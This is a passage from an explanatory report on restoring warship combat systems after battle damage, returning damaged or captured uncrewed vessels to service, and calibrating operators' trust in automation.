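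An explosion that bends the hull can twist a radar antenna slightly out of the alignment recorded in its computer, so that the radar shows a clear picture with targets in the wrong place. An error of half a degree shifts the displayed position of a target 20 kilometres away by about 175 metres. Technicians therefore compare the radar with another sensor, or with a helicopter whose position they know, and enter a correction. A built-in electronic test may not reveal this fault, because the electronics are working.

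The table gives some other ways in which healthy equipment can be useless after a hit.

| What the ship has lost | What still works | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Chilled water | Antenna, transmitter, computers | The radar overheats and shuts down |
| A network switch | Radar and launcher | Each passes its own tests, but targets never reach the launcher |
| The heading reference | Radar | Targets appear to swing round when the ship turns |
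| The common time signal | All sensors | With clocks one second apart, a missile at 300 metres a second appears in two places 300 metres apart |

Finally, someone has to tell the captain what works. "Radar restored" is too vague. It would be better to report that the forward radar can track aircraft on the starboard side, that its cooling depends on one particular pump, and that nobody has yet tested it with the launcher. The captain can then decide whether to turn towards the threat and whether to reactivate the system, which means switching it back on and giving it permission to act. After damage, a captain might allow the system to track automatically but require a person to approve each launch.

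These stages can overlap. One team can lay a data cable while another pumps out a compartment, and a technician can prepare a computer before its cooling returns. But extra technicians at the radar can't make up for a missing pump, so the captain gains most by sending people to whichever stage is delaying the others.

### USS Princeton in 1991

The best-known recovery of an automated combat system took place on 18 February 1991, during the war over Kuwait. The cruiser USS Princeton was protecting minesweepers in the northern Persian Gulf when an Iraqi mine exploded beneath it. According to an official U.S. Navy history, the crew restored both the ship's ability to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles and its Aegis air defence within 15 minutes. Princeton resumed coordinating air defence for nearby ships and stayed for about 30 more hours, until another ship relieved it. The salvage ship USS Beaufort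 came to tow it to safety.

A ship that needed a tow was still able to defend others, which is a strong case for restoring functions before repairing the hull.

How well the 15-minute figure applies to another ship depends on where the damage was. Samuel Cox, an intelligence officer on the regional naval staff who later became the Navy's director of history, writes in his personal account, *H-059-1*, that the mine went off after most of the ship had passed over it, so the worst damage was near the stern. He adds that the explosion also seriously cracked the superstructure, and that the captain later told him the damage was more widespread than he had believed. Accounts differ on the number of mines. Cox mentions early reports of two, while Kellums (2021), in *USS Princeton Commemorates Mine Strike Through Damage Control Readiness*, puts one under the port rudder and another off the starboard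 bow. If Cox is right about the stern, much of the combat system probably escaped the worst of the blast.

No enemy attack tested the restored air defence. A U.S. Naval Institute (1992) article on salvage noted that there was virtually no air action against allied naval forces after the campaign began. The official history doesn't say how many radar faces or missile cells came back. The fifteen-minute restoration is good evidence that the crew had a working system again, but weaker evidence of how well it would have performed in combat.

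In 2021 a later crew of Princeton re-enacted the damage as a drill. According to Kellums, the sailor who coordinated the training said they had to handle "six or seven casualties at once". In naval usage a casualty can be a fire, a flood or a broken machine as well as an injured person. A drill with a single fire would not test whether the crew can work out which fault is delaying repairs to the others.

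The tow also depended on a late decision. Dean writes that American war plans had included no salvage arrangements before the conflict, and that Beaufort was not ordered to the Gulf until November 1990. He adds that salvage ships make about 13 knots and should ideally be within an hour, or about 13 nautical miles, of the ships in danger. A fleet that spreads out to avoid attack would need many salvage ships to meet that standard.

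### Digital repair

Engineers at the US naval warfare centres, which design and test equipment for the fleet, have looked for a quicker way to restore combat systems. In *Battle Damage Recovery*, DeVogel (2024) describes the work at Port Hueneme in California, where he was chief technology officer, and calls the approach "digital repair".

DeVogel begins his case with two damaged ships. In the Second World War, a five-inch gun on USS Lindsey was working again two minutes after a hit. The destroyer USS John S. McCain, which collided with a tanker in August 2017, was not fit for its missions until October 2019. DeVogel attributes the slower recovery to the way modern weapons depend on one another, and notes that the collision flooded machinery and communications rooms.

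Comparing two minutes with two years exaggerates the problem. Lindsey's two minutes refer to one gun and McCain's 26 months to a whole ship, and DeVogel notes that McCain's repairs included upgrades. McCain was also in a peacetime yard, so no one had to find out how much of its combat system a crew could restore within hours. Princeton, whose weapons were also integrated, is a better comparison, and it recovered in 15 minutes. Integration may do a great deal of harm if flooding disables the central equipment that other systems depend on, but little if that equipment survives.

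In 2023 Port Hueneme and the Navy's ship research centre at Carderock, Maryland, modelled a hit on an American destroyer. The team identified the equipment and people the ship would lose, then worked out which systems the crew would need to restore to regain some combat capability. In 2024 Port Hueneme demonstrated hardware that, according to DeVogel, made the digital repair and restored partial combat capability.

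He asks whether digital repairs near the weapon could be effective, but doesn't describe the hardware. One possible arrangement is a spare computer beside a launcher, with a cable that bypasses the damaged part of the ship. If the main computer room floods but one radar face and the forward launcher survive, the spare could take targets from that radar face and pass them to the launcher. The ship would lose most of what Aegis normally does, such as coordinating many engagements at once, but it could still shoot at a missile coming from the side that radar face covers.

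DeVogel's presentation leaves out how long the repair took, which systems came back, whether the test took place aboard a ship or on a bench, and whether sailors or the engineers who built the hardware made the connections. The demonstration is evidence that some form of digital repair is technically possible, but not that a tired crew could do it in smoke or that the hardware would survive the hit.

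### The 2021 audit and what followed

The model used in such work has to match the ship. GAO found in 2021 that the Navy built computer models of each class's vulnerability when it bought the ships, mainly to check that the design could survive a hit. It did not routinely update them afterward. Each model describes the first ship of its class or another early one, so moving a radar or a communications room during a refit could make the model wrong. The model of the amphibious ship USS America did not include major alterations made in 2018. Planners had nonetheless begun to use these models in war games about repair.

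GAO found that the Navy had lost much of its ability to repair ships in wartime. In 1942 workers at Pearl Harbor patched up the carrier USS Yorktown within three days, in time for the Battle of Midway. After the Cold War the Navy gave up shipyards and specialised repair ships, including the type that had restored Stark's communications. By 2020 it couldn't keep up even with peacetime maintenance. Delays from fiscal 2014 to 2020 totalled more than 38,900 days, equivalent to losing about 15 ships a year.

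Some of the gaps directly affect electronics. Officials told GAO that sailors' training often focused on replacing broken parts rather than repairing them, which doesn't help when no replacement can reach the ship. The Navy selected battle spares based on their long production times rather than how likely a hit was to destroy them. In 2017 it set up a team of Aegis experts who could fly out to a damaged ship, but ended the project in 2019. Other Navy organisations continued to work on similar teams.

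GAO counted 15 efforts to improve battle damage repair, divided among eight organisations, with nobody in overall charge. Officials were unsure who would decide whether to rearm a damaged ship or repair it. They generally thought the Navy could handle one damaged ship but were uncertain about several at nearly the same time. GAO recommended that the Navy name a lead organisation, issue guidance on who commands repairs in battle, and set rules for checking and updating its vulnerability models. The Navy partly agreed, saying its engineering headquarters already had the necessary authority, though without a formal designation.

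The Navy has acted on some of this, and GAO now lists the recommendation for a lead organisation as implemented. By July 2022, a headquarters team formed in 2020 was working under a charter for battle damage assessment and repair, according to *Repair CFT Brief for JTEG Forum on "Expeditionary Repair"* (Schwarz, 2022). Schwarz, who led the team, asked what would happen to ships too badly damaged to leave the scene under their own power. Dean lists practice repairs on three retired ships, including Bonhomme Richard, which had burnt beside a pier in 2020.

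Later exercises included damage in the scenario. Breaking Defense (2025) reported from Large Scale Exercise 2025, where the admiral commanding a carrier group had to be ready for news that one of his destroyers was heading home with severe battle damage. A 2026 U.S. Navy message announced a revised instruction that combines changes made since 2020 in how fleets command the response to major casualties on non-nuclear vessels. The instruction helps with GAO's question about command, but a procedure for a fire in harbour won't necessarily show whether to rearm a damaged destroyer during a battle.

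A later GAO audit, also titled *Navy Ships*, found that the Navy's surface ships still lacked spare parts and enough qualified maintenance staff. With a clearer chain of command, the Navy can send a technician to the right ship sooner, but it still needs to train more technicians.

### Valves that find the leak

Automation can do some of the early work after a hit, when few people are available and any delay worsens the flooding. Crewed ships can use the same kinds of fire detectors, water-mist systems and flood alarms as uncrewed vessels. The most useful device for restoring a combat system may be a valve that automatically isolates a burst pipe.

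Suppose a water main runs in a loop around the ship, with valves dividing it into sections. Each valve has a pressure sensor on either side and a small processor that estimates the flow from the pressure difference. In one section, 90 litres enter each second, hoses use 20 and none flows on to the next section. The remaining 70 litres must be escaping through a break, so the valves at both ends close. Pressure recovers in the rest of the loop, which the pumps can still feed from the other direction.

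At that rate, a break that takes sailors ten minutes to find lets 42 tonnes of water into the ship. If the valves close in 30 seconds, about 2 tonnes gets in. The same method can protect the chilled-water pipes, so a break in one section need not stop the cooling elsewhere.

US naval researchers tested valves of this kind around 2000 in a programme called Damage Control Automation for Reduced Manning (DC-ARM). They worked aboard ex-USS Shadwell, a retired landing ship in Mobile Bay, Alabama, where the Naval Research Laboratory sets fires for research. The trials combined smart valves with fire sensors, water mist and a control system that showed a small team the damage. The researchers lit fires and simulated weapon damage. The valves could isolate a broken section without commands from a central computer, which means such valves can keep working after they lose their link to the control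 room.

Shadwell was more realistic than a laboratory, with steel compartments, heat and smoke. But the researchers chose the damage in advance, and the ship was not fighting an air battle at the same time. DC-ARM showed that automation could do specific damage-control jobs with fewer people, but not how well the equipment would work after a real missile hit had shaken the ship's pipes and cables.

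In the presentation *Will Robots Save The Ship?*, British naval architect Manley (2024) asks whether fixed systems will work when needed and whether they will "work too well". A smart valve could mistake several newly opened hoses for a burst pipe and cut off the team using them. It could also correctly isolate a leak in the chilled-water system but leave the radar beyond it without cooling. The crew then needs to know which valve has closed and how to reopen it by hand, or how to supply the radar with chilled water from the other side.

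### Fewer sailors, more automation

Navies want smaller crews for the same reasons they want uncrewed vessels, to save money and put fewer people in danger. But Bartlet and Savage, in *Naval Autonomous Surface Vehicle Recoverability*, point out that the work of recovering a damaged ship has typically determined crew size. This work includes searching compartments, checking bulkheads for heat, closing doors, propping up weakened structure, fighting fires and reconnecting electrical systems. Machines would have to do much of it for a ship to sail with half the crew.

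Automation does more than save wages. A small crew has to choose between fighting the enemy and fighting a fire, and Manley warns that a ship might have to reduce or stop its combat activity until it has dealt with the damage. Automatic valves and water mist free people for the combat system and respond before a team could put on breathing apparatus.

Manley acknowledges that weapon damage may disable the automated systems meant to help a small crew deal with it. Suppose a hit takes 75 people to deal with by hand, or 25 if the automation works. A large crew can spare 90 people for the job and a small crew 35, so both can cope while the automation works. If it fails, the large crew still has 15 people in reserve, but the small crew is 40 short, and some of its 35 may be injured.

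A reliability figure from peacetime doesn't answer this objection, because one warhead can disable several parts at once, as with generators that share an engine room. Designers can reduce that risk with valves that work without central control, batteries near the equipment, and control cables along both sides of the ship. Manley also suggests blast-resistant structure and coatings that swell when hot, both of which protect the ship without power or instructions.

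A large crew is also vulnerable to the blast. The 2023 destroyer model estimated losses of people as well as equipment, and a hit on a crowded compartment could take out many of the sailors needed to restore the ship. But surviving sailors can move to another part of the ship and do jobs nobody planned for, unlike a valve, which can only open or close where it was installed. The crew of Samuel B. Roberts, for example, braced a cracked structure with cables.

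Well-trained crews have a good record of saving damaged warships. In the foreword to *Case Studies in Damage Control*, the Navy's senior enlisted sailor, James Honea, writes that American damage control has been tested in combat only a handful of times in the past 75 years, and that no warship was lost. He gives the crews all the credit. The crew of Samuel B. Roberts deserves it, but the ships in these cases also had enough people to fight fires in shifts, so we can't tell from these cases how a much smaller crew would have done. A navy cutting its crews should at least run drills with the automation switched off partway through, and count how many people the remaining work requires.

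### Robots and AI aids

A robot could do some jobs that fixed equipment can't, because it can move to the damage. Manley compares this with mine hunting, where the Royal Navy has spent over £200 million on uncrewed equipment, largely to keep people out of minefields. He asks why a navy should not do the same for fires and floods. He proposes starting with robots under remote control, then letting them suggest actions for a commander to approve, and only later allowing them to act alone.

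The comparison with mine-hunting holds for the danger to people but less well for the engineering. A mine-hunting vehicle works in open water, whereas a robot on a damaged ship has to climb ladders, open watertight doors and drag a hose across a tilting deck, while steel bulkheads block its radio signals. Manley expects critics to call such robots expensive, fragile and unproven. In 2014 researchers on Shadwell got a two-legged robot to find a small fire and put it out with a hose, but it worked slowly and with people guiding it, and the task was much easier than fighting a fire in a ship under attack.

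Public evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly concerns tools and plans. NCMS's *Pacific Battle Damage Exercise* (2026), produced by an American manufacturing research group, describes an exercise to evaluate repair technology in a maritime setting. Products that do well may go into future battle damage kits aboard ships around the world. The organisers also want crews and yards to use the same tools in routine maintenance, so that they already know how to use them when a ship is damaged. Selecting a tool for a kit is useful, but it is weaker evidence that the tool works than a timed trial in which sailors use it to restore a radar.

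AI may be useful sooner for finding damage than for repairing it. A destroyed compartment can contain hundreds of severed pipes and cables, of which only a few may matter to the radar. DeVogel describes engineers who built three-dimensional models from photographs taken before and after a test explosion, with AI to help find the right pipe or cable to mend. A sailor could photograph the wreckage, and software could match each broken end to the earlier model and mark the pipe that carries chilled water to the forward radar. For this to work, someone has to photograph the compartment again after every refit.

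## Returning an uncrewed vessel to service after combat

Software that compares photographs of a wrecked compartment helps only if somebody is aboard to take them. When a missile damages an uncrewed vessel, the nearest person may be 50 kilometres away, with odd readings on a screen or no readings at all. An officer still has to decide what the vessel may do next. Return to service is a named person's decision that a recovered vessel or system is fit for stated tasks.

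That decision is separate from repair and reactivation, because a vessel can start and steer yet be unfit to operate on its own. In the missile attack imagined earlier, one uncrewed vessel still has radio contact with the destroyer but reports a position 300 metres from where the destroyer's radar places it. Its engine and rudder work, so an operator could steer it home by camera in daylight. If it steered itself, it might run 300 metres outside a channel that minehunters had cleared.

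Merchant shipping is also moving towards requiring a responsible person. The International Maritime Organization's draft code for autonomous ships would make a human master responsible for the vessel in every mode of operation, according to Palbar Misas, Tam and Jones in *Developing Human-Autonomy Teaming Strategies for Maritime Cyber Security Resilience*.

The table lists the decisions in a workable order. Most of it is inferred from ordinary engineering practice, and navies may well have fuller instructions.

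| Step | What someone has to settle | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Recover, abandon or destroy | Is the vessel worth the danger of fetching it? | Inferred, with real cases from 2022 and 2026 |
| Make it safe to board | Could fuel, batteries, munitions or a sudden engine start hurt the boarding party? | Inferred |
| Inspect hull and sensors | What did the hit break, bend or flood? | Inferred |
| Check software and keys | Could an enemy have copied or changed anything? | Partly published, for cyber incidents on crewed merchant ships |
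| Recalibrate | Do the sensors agree with something outside the vessel? | Inferred |
| Test | How likely is a fault that nobody has found? | Inferred |
| Readmit to limited tasks | Which jobs can it do safely now? | Partly published, as reduced operation after a cyber incident |

### Recover, abandon or destroy

A drifting vessel gets harder to find every hour, and an enemy who is closer may reach it first. If a current of up to one knot could have carried it in any direction, it may be anywhere in a circle of about 113 square nautical miles after six hours, and about 1,810 after 24 hours.

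Something like this probably happened in September 2026 to a Dive-LD, a 19-foot (5.8-metre) underwater vehicle made by the American company Anduril. On 8 September Iran's Revolutionary Guards announced that they had captured it at dawn at the entrance to the Strait of Hormuz. The Korea Times' *Iran Guards say seized unmanned US submarine drone in Hormuz* (2026) quotes them calling the capture "a complex intelligence and operational action". The American account is that the vehicle broke down while surveying. Baird Maritime's *Iran says it captured US underwater drone; Pentagon cites glitch* reports a Pentagon statement that it had malfunctioned more than a day earlier, and a Central Command source gave a similar account in DefenseScoop's *U.S. military's Anduril Dive-LD drone was 'dead in the water'*.

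Both accounts could be largely true. Iranian boats could have collected a vehicle that had already failed, though picking up a drifting object hardly needs a complex operation. Iran's embassy in Ghana compared the recovery to pulling a plastic bottle from a fishing net, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iran could potentially reverse-engineer captured US underwater drone*. The American account depends on the word of the military that lost the vehicle, and an official would not explain the malfunction to TWZ for *Everything We Know About The U.S. Navy's Submersible Drone Iran Just Captured*. If the vehicle did fail a day earlier, the Navy had a day to retrieve or sink it. It is unclear whether the Navy tried, or whether it knew where the vehicle was.

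Anduril called the Dive-LD attritable and its loss "an expected possibility". The vehicle's low price is a good reason not to risk a crew for it, but doesn't account for what the captor learns. Central Command said that the captured vehicle was an older model that neither collected sensitive data nor carried classified sonar or radar. *Prize catch beneath the waves* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, claims that the capture could expose navigation data and seabed intelligence. Binnie's *Anduril confirms Iran captured UUV* reports that Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, said the vehicle had worked in the region for months and for thousands of hours. It may therefore hold a record of where it has been. Even if every depth reading is harmless, an enemy could learn from the list of places surveyed which waters interest the Navy.

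Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told Reuters that Iranian engineers could certainly copy the mechanical parts, but he doubted they could get into the software, which reportedly has defences against intrusion. His distinction suggests that a vehicle is much safer to abandon if it erases its keys and logs when someone opens the casing or when its battery runs low.

On 14 September, six days after the Dive-LD announcement, American forces destroyed two small Iranian boats that had tried to take a Saildrone vessel, according to the US military's account in a report by Associated Press (2026). The Tribune's *US destroys two Iranian boats after bid to seize drone near Hormuz* relays what an American official told the news site Axios: the men aboard belonged to the Revolutionary Guards, an aerial drone fired two missiles, and most of the men died. Iranian media described the craft as fishing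 boats, and a provincial official said that fishermen were missing.

Both sides agree that two boats were attacked but disagree about who was aboard and why. The type of boat wouldn't resolve the disagreement, since the Guards can use a fishing boat. Central Command said the Saildrone stayed under its control.

The US military has long maintained that the technology on Saildrones is commercially available and not sensitive, so keeping secrets seems a weak explanation for the strike. The command may have wanted to discourage further seizures or keep the patrol going. Either way, the choice between recovering and abandoning a vessel can involve killing people, and a comparison of purchase prices does not account for those deaths.

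### Boarding and inspection

Sailors from a crewed ship should check a damaged vessel for hazards before they board it. A lithium battery pierced by a fragment or flooded with seawater can catch fire hours later, so the team first uses a thermal camera to look for hot spots from a distance. Fuel vapour may have collected below deck. If a gas system has put out an engine-room fire, the gas may have displaced the oxygen, so anyone who enters needs breathing apparatus until tests show the air is safe.

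The software is also a danger, because a vessel that has lost its radio link may start its propellers when the link returns, even with a sailor in the water beside them. Someone therefore has to disconnect the engines from the controls by hand. Explosives specialists have to deal with any missiles that have been through a fire and make sure that the launcher has no firing command pending. If an enemy has been aboard, the team has to consider booby traps.

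Inspection starts with whatever could sink the vessel on the way home, such as a cracked weld below the waterline or a leaking shaft seal. Sensors come next. Salt water in a connector may cause no trouble until the vessel rolls, and a radar can turn normally behind a cracked cover. A remote operator can do part of this inspection, but only where the vessel has cameras that still work after the hit.

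Recalibrating an uncrewed vessel requires an outside reference, which can also be wrong. The 300-metre gap between the vessel's reported position and the destroyer's radar fix may come from a faulty satellite receiver on the vessel or from false signals sent by an enemy. But the same attack damaged the destroyer, and a slightly twisted radar could produce the same gap. If so, correcting the vessel to match the destroyer would add a 300-metre error to a position that was right. A helicopter with a separate navigation system could hover over the vessel to show which position is wrong.

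### After an enemy has held the vessel

Navies have already recovered vessels from an enemy. On 29 August 2022, an Iranian support ship took a Saildrone under tow in the Persian Gulf and released it about four hours later. The US Fifth Fleet said its response had made the Iranians disconnect the line. Iran's Tasnim news agency said the ship had been preventing an accident in a shipping lane, according to Janes.

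Days later the Iranian warship Jamaran seized two more uncrewed US boats in the Red Sea. NAVCENT's *U.S. Navy Statement on Iranian Incident in Red Sea* (2022) described them as unarmed and taking unclassified photographs. The Times of Israel's *US naval drones briefly seized by Iran returned without cameras* (2022) cites an American official as saying that the Iranian sailors first tried to hide the boats under tarpaulins. Iran held the boats for 18 hours, and they were returned without their cameras. According to USIP, a research institute funded by the US Congress, an official could not say whether the Iranians had removed the cameras.

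A change to the software is harder to see than a missing camera, and 18 hours is plenty of time for a prepared team to copy a memory chip. Nothing public shows that Iran did so in 2022. Arab News' *Iran Guards say seized US underwater drone in Hormuz* reports that the Guards claimed on 27 September 2026 to have seized a Remus 600, another underwater vehicle, and said that specialists had it "for data recovery". Yeni Şafak's *Iran claims it seized unmanned US vessel in Strait of Hormuz* reports a separate claim by the Guards to have taken an uncrewed American vessel at night.

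The keys are the easier problem. These are secret numbers that scramble the radio link and prove that an order comes from the real operator. An enemy with a copy might read the vessel's messages or send it false orders. The fleet should cancel the keys as soon as it suspects a capture, without waiting to see whether the vessel comes back. Each vessel should have its own key, because if ten vessels share one, the capture of any vessel exposes all ten.

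Software is harder to clear. Technicians can calculate a short digital fingerprint of the installed program and compare it with that of the original. But if they use the vessel's own computer for the calculation, altered software can return the expected fingerprint. Taking out the storage and reading it on a separate machine is safer, as is wiping it and reinstalling everything from a trusted copy. Even these methods may miss changes in the small chips inside the radio or the engine controller. For a cheap boat, replacing all the electronics may cost more than the boat is worth.

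Published guidance covers part of this for merchant ships. The International Maritime Organization's 2022 guidelines divide cyber risk management into five elements: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Palbar Misas and colleagues also provide a flow chart of an emergency procedure for crewed ships. Depending on the incident, different people take part, and the ship either returns to normal operation or continues in a reduced mode.

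These procedures are poorly suited to a vessel with nobody aboard. Palbar Misas and colleagues point out that a remote operator relies entirely on the data and connections that are under attack, and may have no one aboard to notice trouble or take manual control. The attacks they list, such as false satellite signals and ransomware, can be carried out without taking possession of the ship. A captor can also open the casing and replace a part, so a captured vessel needs a physical examination as well as a cyber response.

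### What a passed test is worth

Sometimes the two sides disagree about whether a vessel was damaged at all. On 10 September 2026 the Guards announced that they had hit a Saildrone, hull number 5838, at the entrance to the Strait of Hormuz. Naval Today's *US Navy's USV hit in Strait of Hormuz, Iran reports* (2026) notes that the Guards did not say how they hit it or what condition it was in. Barrett (2026), in *US refutes claims that Iran captured Saildrone USV*, describes an Iranian video that purported to show the boat in flames, and quotes an American official as saying that all the Saildrones were "accounted for and fully operational". Despite the headline, Iran had claimed to have hit this boat, not captured it.

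Neither side's statement settles the matter. Iran gave a hull number, so the US Navy could answer the claim with a dated photograph of 5838 afloat. The official could account for a boat with just a radio signal and a position, but calling it fully operational implies that someone has checked its equipment. If that check consists only of the boat's own status messages, it is a self-test and can miss faults.

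Passing a self-test makes a hidden fault less likely but doesn't rule it out. In a hypothetical example, 300 (30%) of 1,000 vessels that return with similar damage have a hidden fault. The self-test catches 80% of faults, so it flags 240 of those vessels and passes 60. It also wrongly flags 35 (5%) of the 700 sound vessels and passes the other 665. Of the 725 vessels that pass, 60 (about 8%) still have a fault.

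A second test, equally accurate and independent of the first, would pass 12 of those 60 faulty vessels and about 632 of the 665 sound ones. The risk that a vessel passing both tests is faulty would then be 12 in 644, or about 2%. But the two tests together would hold back about 68 sound vessels, nearly one in ten.

As with the spare generators, this calculation works only if the failures are independent. A failure here means that a test misses a fault. Suppose a damaged satellite receiver gives positions that are 300 metres off. One test checks whether the vessel follows a planned track, and the other checks whether it can hold its place at a chosen point. Both tests take the vessel's position from the damaged receiver, so the vessel passes both while 300 metres from where it should be.

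In the worst case, the second test only repeats the first. The same 725 vessels pass, 60 of them still faulty, so an officer who believes the risk is 2% is accepting 8%. A partial overlap between the tests also raises the risk. If 30 of the 60 faulty vessels passed the first test because of the shared receiver, they pass again, along with 6 of the other 30. That leaves 36 faulty vessels among the approximately 668 that pass, or roughly 5%.

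A better second test would measure the vessel's position from outside, with a shore radar or a surveyed buoy. Repeating the self-test ten times would add almost nothing if it misses the same fault each time for the same reason.

The risk of a hidden fault also depends on how badly the vessel was hit. If 60% of badly damaged vessels have a hidden fault, a badly damaged vessel that passes a single test still has a 24% chance of having one. An officer should therefore be less reassured by the same "all systems normal" message when it comes from such a vessel.

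### Limited tasks first

The acceptable risk depends on the task. An 8% risk of a navigation fault might be acceptable for the trip home but not for keeping formation at night. The officer therefore approves tasks one at a time and writes down the conditions, such as daylight only, remote steering, or no weapons. A higher risk may be acceptable in battle, because the alternative to sending a doubtful vessel may be to send a ship with 300 people aboard.

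The early tasks are useful as tests. Suppose the hidden fault appears at random, on average once in ten hours at sea, and a crewed ship nearby would notice it. The fault then has about a 14% chance of staying hidden for 20 hours. Of the 60 faulty vessels that passed the self-test, about 8 would remain undetected, which cuts the risk from 8% to about 1%. Escorted sailing can therefore make up for a poor second test if the escort uses its own instruments. In calm weather, however, it won't reveal a fault that appears only in heavy seas.

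The officer should also decide beforehand what would end the trial, such as the vessel straying more than 50 metres from its track. If it strays once, a tired crew short of vessels will be tempted to blame the current, and a preset limit makes that harder. Operators' comfort with the vessel is a separate matter from its fitness for service.

### Ukrainian boats that came back

Ukraine has more experience than anyone of sending sea drones into combat, and some of its boats now return. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, reports that the Magura developed from a single-use attack boat into a multi-purpose craft by the end of 2024. Militarnyi's *5 Russian Ships Hit Mines From Ukrainian-Made Naval Drones* reports that another type, the Sea Baby, laid mines over several weeks in 2023, and that one of the boats exchanged fire with Russian patrol boats. Those missions show that Ukraine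 used the Sea Baby repeatedly, but not that anyone repaired a damaged boat and sent it out again.

In the clearest case, a damaged boat did not return to service. Security Service of Ukraine's *Legendary Sea Baby drone handed over to Museum* describes a reusable boat that had sailed more than 4,000 kilometres over several missions. In December 2024 it fought Russian aircraft, took significant damage, finished its tasks and returned to base. The Security Service then judged it too damaged for its intended use, made it safe and gave it to a museum in Kyiv.

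This was probably the fight in Kerch Bay that Kyiv Post dates to 6 December, though the newspaper had not independently verified the time or place of the service's video. The boat was able to get home but was not fit for another mission. The museum announcement doesn't say what the inspectors found or whether they could have repaired the boat at a reasonable cost.

There seems to be no detailed public account in English of a sea drone that returned damaged and later sailed again. This is only weak evidence that it never happens, because museums want boats from famous battles rather than ones that were quickly repaired, and a service at war has good reason to hide how many damaged boats it can send back to sea.

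## What it means to trust an autonomous system

After a damaged vessel is cleared for limited tasks, one operator may accept every contact it reports, while another with the same screen checks each image by hand and falls behind. Researchers attribute part of this difference to trust. The usual definition of trust, from Lee and See's 2004 review *Trust in automation*, is the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Under this definition, operators need to trust the vessel only if they stand to lose something when it gets a contact wrong.

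### Trust, reliance and confidence in oneself

Reliance is what the operator does, such as letting the vessel steer or accepting its label for a contact. Lee and See put several steps between trust and reliance. What an operator has seen and heard of a system shapes her beliefs about it. Those beliefs shape her trust, trust shapes what she intends to do, and circumstances determine whether she can do it. She may trust a vessel's collision avoidance and still steer by hand, because switching it on takes 40 seconds and the other ship is 30 seconds away. She may also use it despite distrusting it, because she has five more vessels to watch.

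Two other terms are easy to confuse with these. Trustworthiness is how well the system can do the task. Self-confidence is the operator's opinion of her own skill at the same task. The table shows how all four differ, using an imaginary analyst whose software labels sonar contacts as mines or rocks.

| Term | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | The system's actual capability | The software labels 95 of 100 contacts correctly |
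| Trust | The analyst's attitude to the system | She expects it to be right almost every time |
| Self-confidence | Her view of her own skill | She thinks she would get 85 right by eye |
| Reliance | Her behaviour | She accepts 98 labels without opening the image |

People tend to take manual control when they have more confidence in themselves than in the machine. Lee and See cite a study in which a car navigation aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. People can also misjudge how they compare with the machine. In another experiment Lee and See cite, participants had more confidence in themselves than in automation that copied their own behaviour and performed exactly as well. A veteran sonar analyst and a recruit might therefore rely on the same software very differently even if they trust it equally.

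Calibrated trust matches what the system can do in the current conditions. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. They add that trust should be specific. An operator might trust a vessel to hold its course but not to tell a fishing boat from a patrol boat, and might trust its camera less in fog. An operator with a single opinion of the whole vessel will sometimes misjudge some of its functions, even if that opinion is right on average.

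People base their trust in a system on three kinds of information, which Lee and See call performance (the system's record), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). A crew that receives its first medium uncrewed vessel has no record to judge it by and may know only the purpose that the manual or manufacturer describes. Trust based on only one of these tends to be fragile. If the crew also knows how the software separates mines from rocks, one strange label is less likely to make them give up on it.

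### Misuse and disuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named the two ways reliance on automation goes wrong. Misuse is relying on it too much, which can lead people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it.

Lee and See's maritime example of misuse is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to intervene after the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Their example of disuse comes from paper mills, where some operators rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

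People can misuse a system because they don't know how it is set up. Dorton and Harper's *Trustable AI* describes a real incident aboard an American warship that was preparing to deploy. The ship's software labelled each radar track as the most dangerous thing it could not rule out. A junior sailor who didn't know this reported a serious air threat, and the officer in charge of the ship's weapons nearly sent the crew to battle stations before realising that the threat could not be in those waters. The software had worked as designed, but the sailor had mistaken a worst-case label for a confirmed identification.

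Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms. They argue that designers often choose how sensitive to make an alarm without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose an air-defence system follows 10,000 tracks, of which 10 are missiles. It flags all 10 and wrongly flags 1% of the others, or about 100 tracks. Only 10 of its roughly 110 alarms, or 9%, are real. After dozens of false alarms, a crew may start to ignore the system, even though its maker can truthfully describe it as 99% accurate. With the same sensors, designers can usually reduce false alarms only by letting the system miss more missiles.

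A bad outcome doesn't prove misuse. If software is right 95% of the time and the operator has no better way to judge, accepting its answer is sensible even when it is wrong. Parasuraman and Riley use a third term, abuse, for when designers and managers automate a task without due regard for the people left to do the rest of it. The term is useful because "misuse" and "disuse" both imply that the operator is at fault, when the operator may have had little choice.

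### Measuring trust

Researchers cannot observe an attitude such as trust directly, so they either ask people about it or watch what they do. Sailors might rate statements such as "I can rely on this system" from 1 to 5 on a questionnaire. Behavioural measures might include how often sailors accept the system's advice, how often they open an image the system has labelled, and how long they wait before taking over.

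People's stated attitudes toward automation can conflict with how they behave when using it. Lee and See cite research in which people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but were more likely to neglect the automated aids. In another experiment, participants filled in a questionnaire meant to identify people who are complacent about automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, those it identified as complacent caught 53.4% of the automation's failures, while the others caught 18.7%.

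Sailors' answers to a questionnaire about trust can differ from their behaviour for several ordinary reasons. The questionnaire covers automation in general, whereas the behaviour involves one system on one occasion. Behaviour also depends on workload, self-confidence and orders. A sailor whose captain has told her to leave the vessel on automatic will do so whether or not she trusts the system, and on a questionnaire she may write what she believes the Navy wants to hear.

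Even when the two measures agree, a researcher also has to know how accurate the system was to tell whether trust is calibrated. A rating of 4 out of 5 is reasonable for software that is right 95% of the time but much too high for software that is right half the time.

### When damage changes the odds

Battle damage can leave an operator's trust poorly calibrated without anyone noticing. Suppose an operator is used to software that classifies 95% of contacts correctly, so she expects one error in every 20. A blast then knocks a sensor slightly out of line, and accuracy falls to 70%, or about six errors in 20. The labels look the same as before, and the screen may not show the change. If the software displays a confidence score, it may calculate that score using data from the same damaged sensor.

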